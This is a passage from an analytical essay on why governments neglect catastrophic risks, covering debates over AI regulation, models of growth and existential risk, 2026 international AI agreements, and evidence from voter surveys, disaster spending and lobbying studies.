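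In a 2022 essay on Bostrom's paper, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a government with the power to reduce a risk may have no motive to do so. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the first-strike problem "trivial", since the authority could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. Tabarrok replies that states already have the power to solve many easier problems at home but often make them worse. They spend billions subsidising fossil fuels and cars, and few have a national carbon tax. Their farm subsidies encourage farmers to drain aquifers. States do these things to please organised groups, and would still do them if they had more power.

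Tabarrok expects a world state to face the same special interests with weaker oversight. It could spread the cost of a favour over billions more people, it would have more layers of officials, and each vote would matter even less. The arithmetic partly supports him. An expected loss of $10 billion comes to $30 for each American but only $1.25 for each person on Earth, which is too little for almost anyone to campaign over. But a national government can ignore losses that fall on foreigners, whereas everyone harmed would live under a world government. Most victims of a pandemic would live outside the country that caused it, so this difference could outweigh the extra difficulty of organising. Tabarrok accepts that harm across borders is a real problem for nation states, but he gives little weight to removing it.

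Tabarrok also thinks that the rulers of a world state would want dangerous technology for themselves, because they would need weapons to put down rebellions and advanced AI to watch everybody. Bostrom does suggest that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break out. Tabarrok goes further and predicts that the rulers would search for new black balls. That prediction is less convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union drove the world's stock of warheads to a peak of 70,000 because each feared the other, and a government without rivals would have much less reason to build so many.

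Tabarrok's point about tyranny is harder to answer. Governments have carried out many of history's largest killings, often of their own citizens. He cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people, and the communist governments of China and the Soviet Union, to which he attributes perhaps 100 million deaths. None of these cases reaches Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity, but each of these governments ruled only part of the world. If a world government began killing its citizens, they would have no other country to flee to and no foreign army to rescue them. Rulers afraid of losing power might also suppress any invention that could enrich a rival group. That could lead to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom himself counts as an existential catastrophe.

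Tabarrok concludes that a global surveillance state would probably raise the total risk. He can't show this, because the answer depends on how likely a black ball is, and he agrees that nobody knows. But he does show that Bostrom's remedy needs a further argument that the people in charge would use their power well. The two are fairly close on smaller steps. Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could help, and that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons.

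### Whether rules for AI would backfire

Tabarrok applies the argument to national regulation in his 2024 essay on AI. He grants that AI companies impose risks on others and may be moving too fast. But he thinks campaigners need a reason to believe governments would improve matters, and he offers two examples of governments making them worse.

One is nuclear technology. He expects AI rules to have the same effect, slowing civilian products while armies press ahead, so that the worst uses gain ground relative to the rest. The other is the National Environmental Policy Act, the environmental law that exempts oil and gas. It makes US federal agencies review the environmental effects of their projects. He treats the success of the movement behind it as the most AI safety campaigners could hope for. Yet he argues that the law now obstructs clean energy and that its paperwork hurts a start-up more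 than it hurts Shell. He adds that politicians can use fear of AI for their own purposes. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate in 2023, one senator quoted his warning about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

A forum commenter called tlevin replied that all this shows, at most, that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that any specific rule would do harm. To show that, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like environmental review are more common, or more relevant to AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. And if safety campaigners stayed silent, other groups would still push for their own AI rules. Tabarrok answered that even specific proposals can lend support to bad ones. That is true, but it is a drawback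 to weigh against the benefits of a particular proposal.

Another commenter, Mjreard, used the theory of pressure groups to argue that if governments respond to whoever is organised, people who worry about catastrophe should organise too. In his view, they already act as an expert interest group competing with more selfish ones. He compared them to the people who won German funding for solar research in the early 2000s. That research did a lot of good, and its supporters did not have to back the country's restrictions on nuclear power. Tabarrok called the point fair.

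The nuclear comparison also has a weakness that David Mathers pointed out in the same discussion. A government can restrict companies while spending heavily on military AI, so leaving companies alone would not stop the military from developing it. If companies are doing much of the basic research, rules that slow them will slow military projects too.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Tabarrok's critics and supporters that he had for some time thought capture the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question his own work, though he thought a world without regulation would be even more dangerous. He therefore preferred rules that left less room for favours, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their most capable internal systems could do and to publish their reasons for believing them safe. He thought a pause in development would be harder to capture than a complicated scheme,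 although he did not expect a pause to happen. His most ambitious proposal was to move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, where experts from many countries could watch it and vote on each major step.

Tabarrok's essay gives good reasons to ask who would write an AI rule, who would be exempt and who would enforce it. But his general conclusion against regulation goes too far, because it rests on two cases that turned out badly, and his critics listed successes by governments with the same incentives.

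### Whether faster progress brings antidotes in time

Tabarrok's own remedy is to let researchers explore widely and quickly. He argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as vaccines and better protective equipment for engineered viruses. Exploring many directions at once makes it less likely that a dangerous technology will appear without its antidote, and moving fast shortens the wait for the antidote if it does.

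Exploring many technologies at once helps only a little. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each an invention, including one danger and its one antidote, and people survive if they draw the antidote no later than the danger. Their chance is 50% if they draw one ball at a time and about 55% if they draw ten at a time. Developing technology faster can help more. If a danger brings a 1% chance of disaster each year and the antidote is ten years behind, doubling the pace cuts the total risk from nearly 10% to about 5%. But this works only if the antidote also arrives sooner, and clinical trials, factories and legislation may take about as long as before.

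He thinks antidotes exist because good inventions outnumber dangerous ones by something like 500 million to one. But having many good inventions does not mean that one of them counters a particular dangerous one, and Bostrom thinks there may be no protection against nuclear weapons. Somebody must also pay to deploy an antidote. A vaccine stockpile is a public good, and if governments neglect public goods as much as Tabarrok says, they may not fund one.

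Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more careful case for speed, in which wealth does much of the work. Let A be the most that a society's technology allows it to consume, and x the fraction it does consume, after giving up the rest for safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

δ = kA^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. When A doubles, the danger doubles if people consume all of it, but halves if they consume the same amount as before.

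A planner who maximises welfare in this model at first spends everything on consumption, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety. The risk rises and later falls, but it falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value of a further dollar to them. Stagnation would eventually be fatal, because even a small yearly risk adds up if it never declines. With a risk of about 0.1% a year today, the simulated society has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

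That result depends on a planner who serves the public, which special-interest theory gives us reason to doubt. Suppose organised firms kept x at 1 permanently, so that society spent nothing on safety. With the same numbers and growth of 2% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be more than 25% within a century and more than 90% within two. Doubling the growth rate would raise the chance within a century to about 75%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion. So anyone who expects special interests to thoroughly capture governments cannot use this model to argue for faster growth.

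They add that their conclusion is less secure if danger comes from making discoveries, as with Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with them. Faster progress may then raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a richer society might still fail to buy safety if its members can't coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous.

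Whether slowing AI lowers the risk depends largely on whether safety research needs time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that it does, and that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. In his model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Applying the same limit on research to all three stretches this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the figures illustrate the value of delay and are not predictions. They are compatible with the view of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who object to slowing technology across the board but leave room for well-targeted restraint.

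### How far states had got by December 2026

Gan's common limit would have to bind every competitor, and no such limit existed by December 2026. On September 29 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not address speed. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from moving faster. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe.

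Agreements that included governments were even looser. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed a declaration on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

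The two leading powers were at least talking. In September the US government had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but he gave no details. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

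We would expect roughly this outcome if rivalry were the main obstacle. Each side accepts a principle that barely restricts it and avoids anything that would let the other check its progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. But companies that wanted no limits would have welcomed the same outcome, so we cannot tell from the weakness of the agreements whether rivalry or lobbying caused it.

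Other leaders asked for more. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He also indicated that the compact's principles should come before a British law on AI. If other governments take the same view, none of them will legislate until the slowest negotiator agrees.

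## What voters and officials want: election returns, surveys and interviews

Governments may neglect catastrophic risks because voters do. If voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preventing one, politicians would neglect prevention even without lobbying. Researchers have tested this mainly on floods, storms and other natural disasters, which happen often enough to have a measurable effect on election returns.

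### Rewards for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and earthquake planning. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the previous three years. To do this, they compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result.

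Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, at about $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

Federal budgets were similarly lopsided. The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out grants to fire departments, which grew after 2001 mostly because of terrorism.

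| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

To estimate what this neglect cost, Healy and Malhotra calculated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood barriers also work in later cycles, but they wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Assuming 6% wear and 4% interest a year, Healy and Malhotra valued all future savings at about $15 for each dollar spent.

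Given the margin of error, the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is an average over past projects, so the next project would save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones.

Healy and Malhotra found that relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years, and that even preparedness projects begun and finished within one presidential term won no votes. Despite the paper's title, this evidence does not show that voters are impatient. Who received the money mattered more. Payments to individuals gained votes, while relief to local governments, for clearing debris for example, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

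This makes it harder to separate short-sighted voters from special interests. A farmer who receives a crop payment gains something the general public does not, and some of the votes politicians win by providing relief may come from recipients like him. The election returns therefore fit the theory of concentrated benefits about as well as the theory that the public prefers relief to prevention.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) gives another reason not to read too much into the returns. It argues that a disaster can change votes even if voters are rational and don't blame the president for it, because it lets them learn about the president. Voters may respond to relief for the same reason. They can watch a president organise help after a flood, but they learn little from a new levee until the water rises.

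### Suspicion of the spender

Rational voters might even re-elect politicians who they know spend too little on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't know them. Voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public, but they still re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

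A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one mayor in five is self-serving and would take a cut of any levee contract. Half of all towns need a levee, but only the mayor knows whether their town does. If honest mayors built levees only where needed and self-serving mayors always built them, a third of the mayors who built would be self-serving. A challenger has only a one-in-five chance of being self-serving, so voters would do better to replace any mayor who built.

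An honest mayor who wants another term therefore leaves the levee unbuilt even if the town needs it. A self-serving mayor does the same if office is worth more to him than his cut of the money. Since nobody builds, voters learn nothing about their mayor and have no reason to prefer the challenger. They know that half of all towns need a levee and lack one, but they would still suspect a mayor who built one of taking a cut, because self-serving mayors have more to gain from building. Promising to reward builders wouldn't help, because by election day the money is spent and voters can affect only who holds office next.

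In this example, voters distrust the mayor buying the levees, not the levees themselves. A special interest can then block a safety measure without lobbying against it, because the mere possibility that a contractor has bought the mayor's support is enough to turn voters against the measure. An independent engineer who told the town whether it needed a levee would solve much of the problem, since voters could then tell a useful project from a favour to the contractor.

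UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory test of this kind of suspicion by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues. Thirty students in groups of five played a game for real money. Leaders knew what it would cost to prevent a simulated disaster and could exaggerate that cost to the citizens. When leaders profited from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and contributed less to prevention. This supports one step of the argument, but an experiment with thirty students cannot show that suspicion is strong enough to decide elections. Andrews suspects that people would trust leaders more if the leaders committed the money to a definite plan in advance.

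### What people say they want

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed weighted, non-random samples of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, they explained the difference between disaster prevention and relief and noted that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked which the government should put first, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

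People may give the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers looked for signs of this. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Respondents also rated arguments for each side, and found a warning about corruption only moderately persuasive as a reason to prefer relief. This is evidence against the idea that suspicion of corruption holds prevention back.

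In the test closest to an election, each respondent rated two imaginary governors seeking re-election, one who had increased prevention spending and one who had declined to, then rated a similar pair for relief spending. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

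The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would have punished that governor. But the experiment's respondents did not hear an opponent claim that the governor's friends had won the contracts, which is the most likely trigger for suspicion. In *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Georgia Tech's article about the study, Short says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties back it and officials explain the need, but the model's voters cannot tell whether spending is wasteful.

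An earlier national survey, which Gilens and colleagues reinterpret, asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the federal government gave it about 6%. People who slightly preferred relief still wanted a far more even split than they were getting.

In a 2012 survey experiment by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, Americans supported a policy less when its benefits would come later. Much of the drop came from doubt about whether the policy would work over so long a period and whether later governments would keep the promise. Impatience explained little of it. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, making a commitment hard to reverse could win more support than urging people to care about the future.

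### Why votes and surveys disagree

People surveyed strongly support prevention, but election returns show no sign that voters reward it. The simplest explanation is that voters seldom hear about prevention. The respondents who judged the imaginary governors knew exactly what each had done, whereas real voters see relief on television and may never learn that a drainage channel exists. Healy and Malhotra could not fully test this explanation because they had no measure of news coverage. They found that larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which suggests that size alone does not get a project noticed.

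In the late 1990s, the federal programme Project Impact made preparedness more visible by giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and bringing local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the incumbent Democrats' change in vote share was 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

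Ballot measures avoid the problem of attention because voters read about the project before deciding. Gilens and colleagues found eleven disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. One more defeat would have erased the difference, but prevention was no less popular than the average proposal.

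The best-known of these votes supports both sides. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion flood-control measure. A poll two weeks earlier had found 60% in favour, so people voted much as they said they would. But Healy and Malhotra attribute the vote to a burst of concern after Katrina, and point out that concern faded even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall may have been smaller.

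Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators also believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Members of the public who saw their own state's spending and past losses wanted it to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief.

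These legislators misjudged what voters prefer, but they may have been right about how people vote, since a voter can prefer prevention without ever basing a vote on it. A politician who has seen relief win votes and levees win none has read the returns correctly, and will act differently only if voters start to notice prevention. Gilens and colleagues suggest that politicians may also listen more to small, vocal groups, such as flood victims demanding help, than to a quiet majority, though their surveys did not test this.

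### Dangers without precedent

We don't know how far these findings apply to engineered viruses or advanced AI. In 2023, Gilens and colleagues randomly varied whether their questions mentioned natural disasters, public health disasters or both. Support for spending on prevention was almost the same for natural and public health disasters, so it is not limited to floods and fires. But the respondents all remembered Covid-19, so their support may not extend to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI, which no one has experienced.

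Natural and technological disasters also differ in the politics of prevention. Preventing a flood usually means building something, and construction firms profit from that. Governments still spend too little on flood defences, which is good evidence that they can neglect prevention even when no lobby opposes it. Preventing a technological disaster often means restricting a company, which can campaign against the restriction. Studies of natural disasters therefore provide little evidence about whether public support for a safety rule would survive an organised campaign against it.

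Americans say they want caution on AI. In 2025, Gallup asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Because the question mentions slower development, the result is more informative than simple approval of regulation. But the question combines safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

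The question also doesn't show how AI ranks against prices, health care or immigration when people vote. Nor do the defeats of several candidates backed by the AI industry in the 2026 midterms, since voters had many other reasons for their choices. If few people vote based on AI, a politician can side with the industry and lose few votes, even when four in five voters disagree. When rules are weak despite a large majority in a poll, the cause could therefore be lobbying or ordinary inattention, and the two probably work together.

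### What officials say

Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology between late 2019 and 2020 for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. They included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after one. In late 2019, a senior adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only when it was too late.

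When asked what stood in the way, interviewees cited short-term incentives and rivalry between states. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because budget-setters treated emergencies as unpredictable events. An official at an intergovernmental body said that his colleagues responded to mandates from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and competition with other agencies for money. A former government researcher thought many lawmakers had no time, and compared them to "single parents with three jobs".

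Lobbying does not appear in Nathan and Hyams's list of obstacles. This counts somewhat against the special-interest explanation, because the interviewees could have blamed industry anonymously. But the sample was small and included some people who worked for companies, and the researchers recruited through trusted contacts and their recommendations. Officials who have absorbed an industry's view of a risk would not describe that influence as pressure. The interviews also took place before AI companies became large political donors.

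Some of the interviews do show how an organised group could gain influence. Several people said that policymakers deferred too readily to technical experts on what were really policy questions. One interviewee had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on a catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress did not really care about or understand the issue. The change may well have been good, but a company's lobbyist could have weakened a safety rule in the same way.

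Voters' preferences therefore deserve much less blame than Healy and Malhotra gave them. Most people say they want prevention, and they approve it about as often as other proposals when it is on the ballot. But politicians have little to gain from prevention because voters pay little attention to it. Officials deserve much of the remaining blame, since they underestimate public support and rarely have time for distant dangers. *Shocks and Politics* (Bussell 2025) similarly argues that governments prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. The evidence for blaming organised interests is weaker, because none of these studies measured lobbying. They show only that a lobby opposing a safety rule would often face a public that disagreed with it but was not paying attention.

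## What statistics show about lobbying and safety

Simple counts of how often lobbies defeat safety rules that the public would like are misleading. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008, from tax credits for solar power to limits on mercury from coal plants. The table sorts them by how the major energy firms and their trade associations lobbied.

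| Who lobbied | Policies | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Opposition to a policy probably doesn't help it pass, even though the two are correlated. The likelier explanation is that firms on both sides spent money on policies that already had a chance and ignored the ones that didn't.

The correlation between lobbying and safety is real, but several causes could produce it. Firms lobby most where they have most at stake, so a company with a dangerous plant may lobby because the plant is dangerous. Lobbyists also work mainly with officials who already agree with them. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes lobbying as teamwork, in which an organisation supplies research and staff time while a friendly legislator sets agendas and talks to colleagues.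 A senator from a coal state who takes coal money and votes for coal might have voted the same way without the money.

Both habits can make lobbying look more powerful than it is. Proposals blocked before they are drafted make it look less powerful. If an industry's reputation for fighting safety bills stops anyone from drafting one, a researcher who counts bills will find neither lobbying nor a defeated bill.

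### Inspectors and well-connected companies

Enforcement is easier to study than legislation because inspectors make the same kind of decision about many companies. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, compared inspections at 63 privately run US nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They propose that a company spends on politics partly to show its regulator that it is willing to fight. An inspector who expects a political battle over every finding may focus on companies that are less likely to resist.

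Gordon and Hafer built a model on this idea, in which the regulator monitors large donors less than small ones, even though large donors comply less with the rules. They report strong evidence for this in data from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants. They found weaker support for another prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending.

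The companies chose how much to give, so something else about them may explain both the giving and the light monitoring. A large company might give more because it is large, and get fewer visits because its engineers have run reactors for decades. Inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations, which makes it hard to know how much less safe the donors' plants were. Several other things would also have to go wrong before a missed inspection led to a meltdown.

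Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that politically connected Chinese companies had 0.084 worker deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. They studied publicly listed companies in hazardous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction, and counted 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013. They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

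Connected companies were larger and more often state-owned, so Fisman and Wang also compared each company's death rate before and after a connected executive arrived or left. Connections were still associated with about 0.05 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, which more than doubled the rate at those companies. Bad management is an unlikely explanation, because connected companies were more profitable.

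Political connections seem to have worked by keeping inspectors away. Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for major safety violations at companies that gained or lost a connection during the study period. In years without a death, they found violations at 4.6% of the unconnected companies and none of the connected ones, although that gap could be due to chance. In years with a death, they found violations at about 16% of both groups. Investors apparently expected a fatal accident to end the protection. In the 30 trading days after such an accident, connected companies' shares fell over 8% relative to those of other companies, and their extra profits disappeared the next year.

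During these years, several provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which regulators and other local officials could be promoted only if deaths in their area stayed within a target. In those provinces, the death rate was 86% lower afterwards at connected companies and 30% lower at the others. Connected companies also began to receive fewer pollution fines, and Fisman and Wang suggest that they had switched to using their influence to get away with polluting.

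Fisman and Wang stress that the executives were not randomly assigned to companies. A company planning riskier work might hire a former vice-mayor to handle the consequences, although its accidents should then have surprised investors less than they did. Companies also hide deaths, but well-connected ones are probably better at it, which would make the true gap wider than the reported one. Fisman and Wang also found a similar gap in accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal. The evidence on the promotion rules is weaker, because deaths were falling across the whole sample and the provinces that adopted the rules tended to depend more on coal.

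This study is useful for the special-interest argument because both kinds of company operated under the same government, in the same industries and years. Public indifference and rivalry with other countries would have affected them alike, so neither can easily explain the gap. Honest error might explain some of it, if inspectors sincerely trusted a company run by a former vice-mayor. But it is not obvious why they would have stopped trusting it once their own careers were at stake.

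### Mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis

Reckless mortgage lending in the United States before 2008 led to losses for people around the world who had never dealt with the lenders, though it was not a technological risk. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched lenders' lobbying reports with their mortgages in 378 metropolitan areas. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules lent more relative to borrowers' incomes, with an average loan-to-income ratio about 0.15 higher than that of similar lenders, or 8% of the overall average of 1.97. Late payments in 2008 were more common in areas where lobbying lenders had expanded fastest, and lobbying lenders were more likely to get bailout money.

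Igan and colleagues tested whether aggressive lenders are simply more likely to lobby. They found that lobbying on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, was associated with lower loan ratios. They also found that when a state passed a law against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied more cut their ratios further than other lenders did, which suggests that they had been taking risks the law prevented.

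Igan and colleagues still do not conclude that lobbying caused the risky loans, because lenders that are willing to take more risk may also be more likely to lobby. They also cannot tell whether the lenders were cynical or too optimistic. Some may have believed that their loans were sound and lobbied to persuade officials of it. If so, special-interest pressure and honest error are compatible explanations, because the industry passed its mistake on to the government by lobbying.

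They report that 93% of the bills that would have tightened mortgage rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law. This is less damning than it sounds, because most bills of every kind fail. Kang puts the success rate for all bills and joint resolutions in 2007 and 2008 at 4.1%, and by that standard the 7% rate for tighter mortgage rules was above average.

### How often money changes a law

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly chose 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the US federal government and followed each issue for four years. About 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed. Resources accounted for less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary of the book. One reason is that rich groups are seldom all on the same side. On a typical issue, each side is a coalition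 of companies and poorer citizens' groups.

A lobbying campaign can fail even when it has money and no organised opposition. In 1999 telephone companies lobbied to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed them, no organised group objected, and only two members of the House voted against the repeal. The Senate had other priorities and let the bill wait until the session was nearly over. By the time a new Congress met, the budget surplus had gone, which ended any chance of repeal.

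People who want to keep existing policy have the advantage. A proposal has to survive committees, votes in both chambers and the president's signature, while its opponents need to stop it only once, often by pointing to the uncertain effects of change. According to a Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, defenders of existing policy often need not mobilise at all. In response to the book's findings, the Progressive Policy Institute said that a 40% success rate is very high in a city where so little gets done. The book's research team has since returned to the same issues, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* whether the original winners are still winning.

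The effect of this inertia on a dangerous technology depends on what the law already requires. An industry that wants to abolish an existing licence requirement for a risky experiment must get past every obstacle in Congress, and so must people who want to introduce a requirement where no law covers the experiment. New technologies usually begin without laws written for them, so inertia will tend to favour the developers.

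In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, one of the researchers behind the surveys on disaster prevention, found that the average citizen's wishes had almost no independent effect on what the US government did, while the wishes of affluent people and business groups had a substantial one. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time.

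That criticism concerns the influence of wealth more than that of organised business. The influence of organised business matters more for catastrophic risk, because rich and poor people have much the same interest in surviving. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the findings of Gilens and of Baumgartner's team are compatible, because a small top tier of established groups may influence which policies pass even though the total spending on each side of an issue mostly cancels out.

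### Two estimates for energy and climate bills

Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.054 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from about 0.02 to 0.4. Yet the firms made an average profit of between 137% and 152% on their lobbying spending, because the policies were worth so much to them. The average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied over, so lobbying would pay for itself if it changed the chance of enactment by 1 in 2,750.

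Kang's method assumes that firms know what lobbying achieves and stop spending when another dollar would return less than a dollar. If firms overestimate what lobbying achieves, her estimate of its effect will be too high. She also did not model environmental groups as players, and she took the list of policies as given. She warns that some lobbying may shape which policies Congress discusses, and that the mere presence of these groups in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda.

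A study of the Waxman-Markey bill found a far larger effect. The bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 but not the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) used a betting market on whether a US climate bill would pass to identify the companies that stood to lose. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. Expected losers and expected winners spent similar sums on lobbying, but the losers' spending had more effect (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Meng and Rode fitted a model of a lobbying contest to these results and calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage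 points. Earlier research had valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, so the lower chance of passage amounts to an expected loss of about $60 billion.

The 13-point estimate comes from the model, not from evidence about any senator's vote. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other common explanations for the bill's failure. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Edward Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The estimated cost also depends on details of the calculation. In a working version of the study that Rode summarises, the estimates were up to 12 points and $45 billion.

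The difference between 0.05 points and 13 is partly due to scale, because Kang averaged over hundreds of policies, most of which attracted little money. By her formula, spending $350 million to oppose a bill with an even chance of passing would lower its chances by about 2 points if one coalition spent it all, and by nearly 6 if four coalitions split it. Even the larger figure leaves more than half of Meng and Rode's effect unexplained. The two studies may simply disagree, or a bill that threatens whole industries may provoke a kind of campaign that Kang's formula does not describe.

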